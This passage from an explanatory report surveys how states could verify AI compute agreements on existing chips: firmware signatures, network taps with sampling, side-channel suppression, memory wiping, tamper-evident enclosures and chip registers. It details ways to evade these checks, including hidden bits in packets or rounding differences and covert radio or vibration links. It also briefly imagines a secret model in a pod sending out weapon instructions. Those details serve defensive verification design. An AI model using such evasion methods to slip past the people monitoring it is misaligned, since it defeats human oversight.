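Revocation also has to reach the chip, and an owner who wanted to use a stolen key could prevent that by keeping the chip offline. An A100 card without the separate security chip has no revocation feature, so a stolen key could remain usable for the card's whole life.

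Petrie describes a similar problem with genuine firmware that has a flaw. Suppose a chip is running version 6, and Nvidia releases version 7 with a serious flaw, then fixes it in version 8. The owner can skip version 8 and install version 7, because version 7 has a valid signature and a higher number than version 6. Any owner whose chip still runs older firmware can therefore exploit a flawed release even after Nvidia has fixed it, so Petrie wants thorough testing before each release.

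#### Signatures from several parties

Petrie and Aarne would build a stronger rule into new hardware. Their flexHEG processor would accept an update only if enough members of a group chosen in advance had approved it. Different kinds of update could require approval from different members, and an update could change the rules for approving later ones.

At start-up, the H100 checks only for Nvidia's signature. Nvidia could write firmware that required additional signatures before accepting an update, but it could also sign a replacement without that requirement. Anyone who stole Nvidia's key could do the same.

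Splitting the key would avoid changing the chip. In RSA, a common signature method, the secret key is a number *d*. To sign a file, the signer first calculates its hash, *h*, then raises *h* to the power *d* and takes the remainder after dividing by a public number, *N*. Nvidia could split *d* into two random-looking numbers, *a* and *b*, that add up to *d*. It would keep *a* and give *b* to a treaty organisation. Each would calculate its own part of the signature:

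h^a × h^b = h^(a+b) = h^d (all as remainders after division by N)

Multiplying the two partial signatures gives the signature the chip already expects, which neither party could have produced alone. Cryptographers have more complicated methods for other types of signature and for letting any two of three parties sign.

Splitting the key would force a thief to break into two organisations instead of one. But Nvidia has held the complete key since before it sold the chips, and it cannot prove that it has destroyed every copy. A state that already suspects Nvidia of planning to sign a hidden function would have little reason to believe that Nvidia could no longer do so.

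Adding signers also makes updates easier to block. If the United States and China both had to approve each release, either could hold up an urgent security fix during an unrelated dispute. If Nvidia were a third signer and any two signatures were enough, no single party could block a release, and the two governments could continue if Nvidia stopped taking part. However, any two signers could also approve something the third opposed.

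#### Published source code

Outsiders could compile the published firmware code and check that the result is identical to the file Nvidia signed. A verifier could then use attestation to confirm that a particular H100 is running that file. These checks would make it much harder for Nvidia to add an obvious hidden function.

Firmware is only part of the system, however. Petrie and Aarne note that auditors may find it harder to verify firmware on a proprietary chip than on a dedicated processor designed for inspection. A line of code might write a number to an undocumented part of the GPU, and the auditors would have to rely on Nvidia to tell them what that does. Nvidia also designs the circuits that measure the firmware.

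Aarne and Petrie suggest that new hardware could use open projects such as OpenTitan (a security chip design), seL4 (a small operating-system kernel) and Caliptra (a design for the part of a chip that checks its start-up code). These projects have limited resources, but governments could fund them. None of them would replace the start-up check in GPUs that Nvidia has already sold.

Nvidia would also have commercial reasons to refuse to publish the code. It rejected Lapsus$'s demand for open-source drivers, and SemiAnalysis describes its software as a major advantage over competitors. Nvidia could instead let auditors read the code under a confidentiality agreement. That might satisfy an American regulator, but a foreign government would want to send its own experts, and Nvidia or the US government might not allow that.

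#### Outside audit

Auditors could examine how Nvidia stores its keys and what it signs. For example, they could log every firmware release and compare the log with the measurements that GPUs report. A measurement that matched no logged release would suggest that somebody had signed firmware outside the approved process. This comparison could expose a special version sent to a few chips, but not a flaw hidden in the version everyone used.

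Aarne and Petrie propose looking for hidden flaws through a detailed international review in which designers justify each choice. A designer who deliberately included a weakness might struggle to explain why a safer option was worse. Such a review works best while the design can still change. Reviewers of the H100 might find a suspicious circuit but be unable to remove it.

Even if the vendor is honest, a commercial design may not be secure enough. Aarne and Petrie expect chip companies to compromise on security testing in the rush to release products before their competitors. They add that buyers usually cannot judge a product's security, so companies face little market pressure to fix the problem.

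### Two keys, or two processors

If states cannot agree on a single designer, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two security processors in each device, one from each rival bloc. Both would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. China and the United States could then each trust the device without trusting the other's processor. In their example, security costs rise from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price, which Aarne and Petrie think states could accept.

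Nobody can add a second processor inside an H100, or replace the key its start-up check relies on with one that two governments control. If the US government and Nvidia want to monitor chips in American data centres, the existing key may be good enough, if Nvidia protects it better than it protected its driver certificates. But China would have to rely on evidence that an American company could falsify on its own, and splitting the key or publishing the code would only partly reduce that risk. To monitor American H100s, China would need evidence that remained valid even if Nvidia's firmware reported false information.

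## Can network monitoring verify old chips without trusting them?

A verifier that doesn't trust Nvidia's firmware can ignore what a GPU reports about itself and monitor the traffic on its network cables instead, because prompts, training data, answers and finished models all have to travel into or out of a cluster. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how two rival states could use that traffic as evidence. The design doesn't depend on any security feature in the chip, so in principle it could cover a Huawei accelerator or an A100 without a separate security chip, as well as an H100. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, published the paper as a working draft to attract criticism, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

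### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The chatbot runs on a pod, a group of a few hundred accelerators with very fast connections to each other and a slower link to the rest of the data centre. The verifier has fitted a network tap to that link.

1. The request enters the pod and the answer leaves over the same link. The tap copies both as part of one stream, along with file transfers and other customers' traffic, and doesn't try to interpret any of it.
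2. The tap calculates a hash of each group of data packets, signs it and sends only the signed hash to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the owner an identical copy, so the owner can check that the hash is correct and that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The owner keeps the original data, with a log that describes each stretch of traffic, such as "answer to request 294".
4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a sealed group of computers inside its own data centre.
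5. Those computers hash the data again. If the result matches the hash the verifier already holds, they run the request through the model the owner declared and compare the new answer with the recorded one.
6. They then check whether the work broke any rules, for example by using an unapproved model. A result leaves the sealed environment only if all the computers agree on it. If they find no problem, the result might be nothing more than a list of the hashes they checked.

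The hashes stop the owner from rewriting its records after learning which ones the verifier wants to see. If the owner cannot produce data that match the hashes, it fails the check outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different answer, the two sides have to investigate.

The sealed environment would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would receive the same data and do the same work. Neither state would have to trust the other's processors, only some simple optical parts that both can inspect, such as a splitter, the simplest kind of which is two glass fibres fused together. Cankaya prefers this to designing a chip that both sides would trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on that problem and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

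Re-running a large model still takes fast GPUs, which the verifier may not trust. A small, simple processor would therefore give the GPU the request but withhold the recorded answer. A compromised GPU could not fake a match without access to that answer, so the verifier could even check the owner's work on the same type of chip the owner uses.

### Why checking a small sample can deter cheating

Suppose an owner commits n violations and the verifier checks each one with probability p. A single violation escapes with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

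1 − (1 − p)^n

If the verifier checks one request in 200 (p = 0.005), an owner who makes ten forbidden requests has a 5% chance of being caught. The chance rises to 39% for 100 forbidden requests and to more than 99% for 1,000. This assumes that the verifier picks its samples independently and recognises a violation whenever it checks one.

Cankaya uses the same formula with p as the share of records that break the rules and n as the number of checks. If 0.1% of an owner's records are violations, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That is true whether the owner has a million records or a billion, so the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the cluster.

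But in Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% would still be 17 million requests. If only 1,000 of the 17 billion were forbidden, 3,000 checks would have about a 0.02% chance of finding one. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting mass use of a forbidden model than at detecting a few dangerous questions about biological weapons.

The verifier doesn't need to catch every violation, because the design is meant for an opponent who wants to cheat in secret. In this model, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure exceeds the expected gain. If cheating were worth $1 billion to a state and exposure would cost it $10 billion, any detection chance above 10% would be enough. The owner also keeps the data, so the verifier can recheck old records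 with better software, and a cheat would have to evade tools that don't exist yet. None of this would deter a state that was ready to leave the agreement openly.

### A gateway for all of a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the tap. Its gateway sits between a data centre's internal network and the outside world, and in a large data centre many such devices could share the work.

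The gateway has to do more than copy traffic, because an owner could hide messages in packets that look normal. Each packet carries labels, such as a port number, that the sender can often choose. An owner could send one hidden bit by choosing port 5000 for "no" and 5001 for "yes". The gateway overwrites these labels with random numbers that the owner and the verifier both contribute to, so neither can control them. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message. It leaves the packets' contents unchanged and hashes them.

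The data rates are manageable for a cluster that only runs trained models. Cankaya and colleagues consider 100,000 Hopper GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. If the data centre sends every token separately, with about 200 bytes of formatting, the total is 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) a second. They calculate that one programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits a second using about 13% of its circuits.

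The owner would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which would need about €22.5 million of hard drives. At $25,000 each, the GPUs would cost $2.5 billion, so the drives would add about 1%. This estimate excludes the machines to hold the drives and any backup copies. Sending several tokens together and compressing the records could cut the volume to a small fraction.

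Training is harder to monitor because the GPUs constantly exchange results between servers. The verifier must either treat the whole cluster as one unit and tap only its outside links, or tap internal cables that carry far more data. The engineering company Amodo Design is still investigating whether optical splitters work reliably at those internal cables' speeds.

The gateway is still a proposal. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/8,000 of what their example cluster would need. Others have built some of the parts. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from traffic, and the German stock exchange has used 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its trading data. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months. It would then need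 testing against expert attackers because, unlike the stock exchange's devices, it would have to withstand attacks by a government that owns the building it sits in.

### Results that do not reproduce exactly

Re-running a request is good evidence only if an honest owner's answer comes out the same the second time. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. A GPU may change the order depending on how many requests it is handling at once, and occasionally the resulting difference changes which word the model chooses.

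A verifier could tolerate small differences, but then an owner could choose among the tolerated answers to send hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues take an estimate of about 0.1 hidden bits per token from earlier research. Across 200,000 GPUs running at full capacity, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They expect this to be by far the largest leak left after the gateway has cleaned the traffic. Faking hardware failures to send messages would leak only about one kilobit a day.

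Cankaya replies that the differences are predictable. A checker can repeat the calculation exactly if the owner records the model of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided between GPUs and how many requests each GPU was processing at once. Only the last, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition in software for Qwen3 4B, a small open model, using an emulator not built for speed. DeepSeek has published software that it says makes a leading model's results reproducible with little loss of performance.

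These results make the 40-megabit leak look fixable, at least for running models. They do not yet show that a verifier could re-run enough of a large cluster's work at a reasonable cost, or that the logs would be reliable if the owner tried to deceive the verifier.

Cankaya's alternative to the sealed environment is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. The owner would produce the proofs, so the verifier's computers would never handle the owner's secrets. In one published experiment, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight Llama model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. But current proofs do not reproduce a GPU's rounding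 exactly, so they would have the same trouble with small differences.

### Signals that bypass the cables

An owner could avoid the taps by sending data another way, such as by radio, through the power lines or as vibrations in the floor. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) collects measurements of how fast such hidden links can be. The last column of the table gives the time needed to send a model with 70 billion weights at each speed, assuming one byte per weight.

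| Hidden link | Measured speed | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration through 6 cm of steel | 17 megabits a second | 9 hours |
| Ultrasound across 6 m of air | 180 kilobits a second | 36 days |
| Radio from ordinary memory chips, through a 15 cm concrete wall | 100 kilobits a second | 65 days |
| Changes in a processor's power use, read from the power line | 1 kilobit a second | 18 years |

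Different researchers made these measurements, and none tested a guarded AI data centre. Some used purpose-built equipment that an inspector might find. The radio and power-line links are more worrying in that respect because they used the computer's normal parts.

MIRI doesn't try to block every signal. It aims to keep hidden links below a few kilobits a second, which is much cheaper. The method relies on a standard formula for the most data a noisy link can carry:

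C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the number of bits per second, B is the range of frequencies available, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. To limit a radio link with a 1-gigahertz frequency range to one kilobit per second, the verifier must make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

To disrupt hidden transmissions, the verifier can surround the pod with sheet metal, which weakens the signal, and run a jammer, which adds noise. Sensors can detect unauthorized transmissions either while the jammer pauses briefly or by subtracting its noise, which the verifier knows because it generated it. Filters and similar devices reduce signals sent through the power cables. Inspectors also open some of the servers to look for hidden transmitters, and may take a few apart completely.

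MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price. The design is an example from a three-week literature survey, and nobody has tested the combined defences. The survey also leaves open whether inspectors who dismantled hardware would find a device that a state had hidden well.

The target of five kilobits a second may be too loose. Sending the 70-billion-weight model at that rate would take more than three years, so the limit would protect well against smuggling a model out. But the same link could carry about 54 megabytes of text a day, easily enough for a secret model inside the pod to send out instructions for a weapon it had designed. MIRI thinks such slow links would be nearly useless for running a model secretly across several sites, especially if the verifier also wiped the pod's memory from time to time. That doesn't cover a model that runs entirely within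 one pod and only has to send out a short answer.

### Work that never crosses a tapped cable

An owner could also train a forbidden model inside a pod and leave it there. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their gateway prevents the results of secret work from being removed but doesn't directly prevent the work itself. The gateway also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, because customers can type whatever they like.

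One response is to account for the pod's chip-hours, as attestation does, but with evidence from outside the chip. Re-running a sample of the declared work would show how much computing it needed.

The verifier can also wipe a pod's memory by filling all of it with random data that cannot be compressed, then ask for randomly chosen pieces and time the replies. If the owner has kept a secret model in that memory, some of the random data will not fit, and the pod will fail to return it in time. Cankaya estimates that wiping a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes and wiping its solid-state drives several hours, during which the pod could not serve customers.

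The owner might cheat by storing some of the random data on another server and fetching it when asked. Reading a server's own memory takes about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from a neighbouring server takes one or two. A precise enough timer could in principle detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration over a data-centre network. The alternative is to disconnect the pod during the wipe. Amodo Design has run first experiments on wiping memory for AI verification, which Cankaya describes as early-stage work in progress. Earlier researchers tested timed memory checks on other kinds of devices, mostly with the timer very close to the memory.

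*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a simpler way to limit secret training without reading the traffic. The verifier would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict the group's outside link. The link could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volume of data that groups exchange when they train a model together. This would need physical access and minor changes to existing equipment, but no access to the owner's code.

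A group of 128 H100s would take about seven months to perform 10^24 operations and more than six years to perform 10^25. A bandwidth limit alone would therefore protect a treaty with a 10^25 ceiling quite well. For a 10^24 ceiling, the verifier could also wipe each group's memory every month, so that an owner with no hidden storage would have to keep starting again.

### Access, secrecy and cost

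All these methods require the owner to let a rival's equipment and inspectors into its data centre. Cankaya assumes that cameras or guards watch the site's perimeter, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters or touches a machine. Sealed casings would help, but Cankaya doubts they could resist a capable state without people watching them. The guards might come from several countries and watch each other as well as the hardware. The system would not cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

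The owner's secrets could leak even though only hashes leave the building. A model might choose from about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard format, the verifier could hash every possible token and read the customer's text by looking up the matches. Cankaya and colleagues recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens, which would leave too many combinations to try.

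The sealed environment is a greater danger to the owner than the taps, because it contains computers that the verifier controls and that handle model weights and customers' data. Cankaya warns that even a leak of a few bits from it could matter. The verifier's computer could leak one bit by failing on purpose, so the two sides would have to agree in advance how many failures to accept before investigating.

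Cankaya thinks owners would accept monitoring equipment that cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitored, and ideally less than 1%. The estimates for storage and for blocking hidden signals are each around 1% or less. Together they might exceed 1% even before the cost of guards and sealed clusters is added, but they are well under 10%. Cankaya also makes it a design requirement that states be able to install the system within weeks or months, which looks very optimistic while so many of the parts have yet to be built.

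### Telling a fault from a violation

A failed check might mean that the owner has cheated, that a drive has corrupted a file or that the checking software has made a mistake. If honest work failed only one check in 100,000, a verifier making 10,000 checks a day would still get a false alarm about every ten days.

Treating each alarm as a treaty violation would soon destroy the agreement. But if the verifier routinely excused alarms, an owner could pass off real violations as faults. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

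Cankaya proposes testing the system first to learn which errors are common. The two sides would then agree on steps in which the owner reveals more and more about a suspicious record until they can tell whether it was a fault or a violation. The draft does not specify those steps, partly because they are a political question. An owner will be reluctant to reveal a secret model to explain what may be a broken drive, so the steps could be as hard to negotiate as the technical design.

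### Which approaches work on existing chips?

Baker and colleagues describe six approaches to verification, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself if states developed it fully, and a regime could combine several in case one failed.

| Approach | Use on chips already sold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Only if they are secure enough; otherwise someone must replace the chip | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
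| Network taps | Yes, for some versions | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Yes | Probably need separate trusted clusters to re-run work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Yes | Depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Yes | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Yes | Other countries may find the evidence hard to check |

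A power meter could complement a network tap by measuring electricity use, which the owner cannot hide by falsifying a log. If a cluster draws enough power for 10,000 busy GPUs but the declared work needs only 7,000, the verifier has reason to ask about the other 3,000. However, it is difficult to estimate how many GPUs are busy from power use, because different jobs use different amounts of power and an owner could write code that makes its power use misleading.

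Five of the six approaches can therefore work on old chips, but they are not equally ready. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that inspectors with enough access to a data centre can often make up for technology that isn't ready. If states signed an agreement soon, they would have to rely mostly on people to monitor the old chips, adding the taps as engineers finished and tested them.

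## Can tamper-evident enclosures and add-on processors be fitted to existing servers?

Inspectors cannot look inside every server every day, and a network tap misses work that stays within a pod. A small monitoring processor inside each server could fill both gaps if the owner could not secretly remove it or feed it false information. This is the retrofit version of flexHEG, in which a secure enclosure would protect the monitor, called a "guarantee processor". ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned Petrie and Aarne to study the design.

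### What the added processor would do

The guarantee processor would check the work locally and sign a certificate that the work met the rule, so the verifier would not need to see the owner's data. The processor can be much smaller and simpler than a GPU, so its makers could publish the whole design and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. In a talk on flexHEG, the researcher known as davidad said that no future firmware update should be able to make the device a tool for covert surveillance.

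In Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious version, the server reports each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of numbers, as it happens. The guarantee processor reads part of the GPU's memory and repeats a random sample of the arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving this processor about 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power, enough to recheck the work of one of the GPU's 192 main processing units.

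Enforcing a treaty limit on training also requires adding up the operations performed by many accelerators. Each guarantee processor would attach a list to everything it sent, showing every accelerator that had contributed to its data and how many operations each had performed. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each accelerator kept only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own operations twice. Separate entries for A and B give the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes.

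An owner could try to split a large training run by stopping just below the limit and loading the partly trained model into a "new" run as ordinary outside data. Petrie and Aarne would delay the use of any outside data that an auditor hasn't checked. With a limit of 10^26 operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 would take at least 30 months.

### Where to put the processor

The simplest place to fit an add-on processor is a spare PCIe slot, the standard socket for adding drives and cards to a server. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory through this connection. But an H100's memory moves about 3,000 gigabytes a second and the connection carries about 128, so the card could read at most about 4% of the traffic. The data also pass through other components, which a skilled owner might alter to return false readings. Nvidia's confidential computing feature blocks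 this kind of direct reading, so a server could not use both at once unless Nvidia changed the feature.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for an outside developer. GPUs in different servers exchange their results through these cards, which often already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. If the guarantee processor controlled the encryption keys, it could restrict which other servers a GPU could work with. It could break up a large training run but not stop a job that fits inside one server, because the GPUs there communicate over NVLink instead. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier in its cloud servers. But the large cloud companies have built their own systems around their network cards, and replacing the cards would be expensive.

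Some newer servers put the baseboard management controller on a replaceable module. Swapping that module would disrupt the server less than swapping the network card, because the controller has little effect on the accelerator's performance. But the main flow of data does not pass through the module, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. Typical servers have the controller built into the main board, which rules out this option.

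A power sensor needs no access to the owner's data and works with any maker's chips. Petrie and Aarne report that a flexHEG prototype already takes high-resolution power measurements. Power readings are hard to interpret, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests a way to calibrate them. An inspector would read the code of the owner's usual, permitted jobs and record their power use and network activity. The inspector would return only if later readings didn't match. An owner might still disguise forbidden work to match the recorded pattern.

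| Place | What it can observe | Can it stop the chip? | How an owner could separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare slot | Samples of GPU memory | Not by itself | Unplug the card |
| Network card | Traffic to other servers, samples of GPU memory | Only work spread across several servers | Add another network connection |
| Management module | Power use and the server's condition, possibly GPU memory | Usually, by switching off the server | Put the original module back |
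| Power sensor | Electricity use | Only if it includes a switch | Supply power through another cable |

Any of these devices could be bypassed without much difficulty in an open server, so a retrofit depends heavily on its enclosure. A guarantee processor built into the accelerator would be much harder to separate from it.

### Casings that reveal tampering and casings that respond to it

Petrie and Aarne suggest making a casing tamper-evident by adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials. Some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but an owner would have to defeat many seals without leaving a trace.

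Suppose an owner has 10,000 sealed servers with eight H100s each. To get 1,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^24 operations in a month, the owner would have to open 125 servers. If opening a server always left visible damage, an inspector who checked 50 servers at random would have about a 47% chance of finding at least one that had been opened. Checking 300 would raise the chance to about 98%.

A tamper-responsive casing is meant for owners who no longer care about inspections, so it has to detect an intrusion as it happens. Its sensors might include a fine mesh of wires in the walls, whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills through it. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) describes another sensor, which sends radio waves through the protected space and raises an alarm if their "fingerprint" changes too much. According to Petrie and Aarne, tests of whether it detects intrusions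 had used only metal probes.

The casing could respond to tampering by erasing secret keys or permanently damaging the chip. Petrie and Aarne think a high-voltage pulse would suit a retrofit, because it requires no change to the accelerator's design. The sensors would need a battery, or an owner could cut the power before opening the casing. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, suggests making the loss of power trigger the destruction. That would stop an owner from defeating the sensors by letting the battery run down, but a faulty battery could destroy a working GPU.

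An enclosure can also work without a battery by calculating a secret key from tiny, random variations in its casing. Opening the casing changes the measurements, so the device can no longer recreate the key it needs to sign reports. Calculating the key can take several seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. Losing the key also doesn't necessarily stop the GPU from running. The GPU's maker could encrypt the firmware with the key, but an attacker who obtained one unencrypted copy could use it on every chip.

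### How well do existing secure devices work?

Banks and other companies already use tamper-responsive devices to protect cryptographic keys. FIPS 140, the American standard for these devices, has four security levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken them, but neither company publishes much about its protections. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though they cannot estimate the cost per device.

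One of these products is a whole server, which HashiCorp's *Private Machines* calls the first "cloud-ready server" certified to Level 4. If that description is accurate, designers can protect something much larger than a small cryptographic card. An AI server is still harder to protect because of its heat and need for repairs.

Many security devices can stay sealed for their whole lives. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small module covered in epoxy resin, inside a case with a security seal. Technicians could not easily repair a GPU encased in resin, and the resin could trap its heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that much of the research on hardware security concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas AI chips draw hundreds of watts.

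A B200 can produce 1,200 watts of heat, so eight can produce almost 10 kilowatts, all of which has to leave the tamper-evident enclosure. Designers could place a thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but the layer would have to conduct heat extremely well. They could instead enclose the cooler too, but in an air-cooled server the enclosure would then need openings. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, and using a radio sensor to detect changes in the foam. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant could circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

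### A board, a server or a rack?

A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it doesn't have to fit closely around a particular chip. A rack-sized enclosure could follow standard rack dimensions and hold several kinds of accelerator. But larger enclosures need more frequent repairs, and a single break-in gives the attacker more GPUs.

The table applies the failure rate that Meta recorded while training Llama 3, about one GPU-related failure per H100 every nine years.

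| Enclosure | GPUs inside | GPU failures a year | Enclosures for 16,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator board | 1 | 0.1 | 16,000 |
| One server | 8 | 0.9 | 2,000 |
| One large rack | 72 | 8 | About 220 |

A sealed rack would therefore have a GPU failure about every six or seven weeks, although a restart would fix some of these failures. Other parts fail too. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack could keep working without repairs. Spares are easier to use in Nvidia's NVL72, whose 72 GPUs connect through central switches, than in Google's TPU clusters, where data pass from chip to chip and one failure can disrupt the route.

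Alternatively, technicians could open the enclosure for repairs while inspectors watch, then fit a new seal. That would work with a tamper-evident casing, but owners could use frequent repairs as cover for tampering. For existing H100s, it is probably best to enclose each server as a unit. This would take an eighth as many enclosures as sealing each GPU separately, and the operator could take one server out of service without shutting down a whole rack.

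False alarms are also a problem for tamper-responsive casings. Suppose each casing raised one false alarm every 100 years. A cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have 160 false alarms a year with a casing around each GPU, or 20 with a casing around each eight-GPU server. If every alarm destroyed the GPUs inside, the cluster would lose 160 GPUs a year either way, worth about $4 million at $25,000 each. That is far fewer than the roughly 1,800 ordinary failures a year expected at Meta's rate, but the destroyed GPUs could not be repaired, and the owner would blame the verifier. If an alarm erased keys instead, inspectors could examine the server and restore it, but this would be less effective against an owner who had abandoned the agreement.

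### Prototypes

The 2024 flexHEG memo predicted that a well-organised research effort would demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. Since the memo, several groups have worked on separate parts of the design. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at a security conference in August 2025, reported that physical destruction could work as a tamper response, but left safe handling and the connection to tamper sensors for later work.

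The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures specifically for AI hardware. In a recruitment post by jonathan h, the company claims that its product prevents changes as small as a few nanometres to AI chips and stops attackers from disabling governance features on the chip. Another team, listed in PL Network's directory, is designing open, tamper-proof GPUs and other hardware that can enforce rules locally. The team says it has shown prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere and has raised initial funding from philanthropists.

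Defence customers also want secure GPUs. In August 2026, MMEC's *GUARD* (2026), a factsheet from an American microelectronics consortium, announced a prototype module based on existing commercial GPU technology. The module is for military and commercial computing outside data centres, where small size and low power use matter. The project could produce useful protection methods, but because the module is new hardware, it would not secure an H100 server already in use.

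### Could a retrofit be ready in under two years?

Scher and Thiergart write that one version of flexHEG "could likely be designed and tested in less than two years" and then added to existing chips. This estimate covers only development. For a version that checks a chip's location, they estimate one to two years for development and another year to manufacture and install the devices, or two to three years in total. They estimate two to five years for versions that limit or monitor what a chip computes.

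Petrie and Aarne similarly estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready to deploy in one to three years, and a full system in two to four if it is easy to integrate with existing hardware. If it isn't, the full system would have to wait for chip designers to build it into new accelerators. Two years is therefore a plausible target for a simple device with a tamper-evident casing, but optimistic for one that can reliably identify what a GPU is computing. The prototypes so far don't settle the question, because they test a sensor or a destruction mechanism separately and not combined in a hot, busy server.

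Money is probably not the main obstacle to development. Petrie and Aarne describe a programme costing $10 million to $100 million, and their estimates for its projects add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years before final integration. At $25,000 each, the 4 million Hopper GPUs sold outside China would cost $100 billion, at least a thousand times the cost of the programme.

Installation could be harder. Four million GPUs would fill 500,000 eight-GPU servers, so finishing in a year would mean fitting about 2,000 servers every working day. Technicians would have to shut down each server, and before sealing it, inspectors would have to check that the owner had not already altered it. Scher and Thiergart point out that a retrofit also depends on finding the chips first, through owners' declarations, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They consider retrofitting less reliable than adding the protection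 to new chips at the factory.

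## What can be done with chips that cannot be retrofitted?

Some old chips will never get a retrofit. Huawei is unlikely to sign an update for an American-led verifier, an A100 card without a separate security chip cannot prove what firmware it is running, and some owners will refuse every update. For these chips, a verifier has to rely on knowing where they are and controlling who has them.

| Option | Who must cooperate | Cost to the owner | Evidence that it was done |
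|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and random inspection | Chip makers, sellers and owners | Paperwork and occasional visits | Chips on site match the makers' sales records |
| Limit on unmonitored clusters | Sellers and owners | Larger clusters must be split up or declared | Sales records and inspections, both weaker for small sites |
| Recall for a retrofit | Owners and a workshop the verifier trusts | Lost use while the chip is away | A record of each refitted chip |
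| Purchase and destruction | Owners and a government that pays | The chip, in return for a price | Witnessed destruction and a certificate |
| Relocation to a monitored site | Owners, the host data centre and the government | Moving, downtime and loss of physical control | Counts at both ends, escorts and cameras |
| Verified power-off | Owners and resident inspectors | All income from the chip | Power readings, cameras and inspectors |

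### A census of old chips

Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chip makers' records and any registers that governments already keep. They would set a low threshold for registering data-centre chips, because a register is cheap and would make it much easier to tighten oversight later if those chips proved more dangerous than expected. A 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk had already proposed such a register, based on the unique and relatively hard-to-remove numbers that makers put on advanced AI chips. Whoever kept the register would update it each time a chip changed hands and track damaged and retired chips.

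After the census, Aarne and Petrie hope manufacturers could recall "some fraction" of the chips and retrofit them. The rest would stay with their owners, subject to random inspections. An inspector would check that the registered owner still had the chip and that the chip was not part of a powerful unregistered cluster.

Suppose an owner registers 20,000 H100s and secretly moves 200 of them elsewhere. An inspector who asks to see 300 chips chosen at random from the register has about a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip. Registration therefore helps against secret clusters, but it gives no evidence of how owners use their declared chips.

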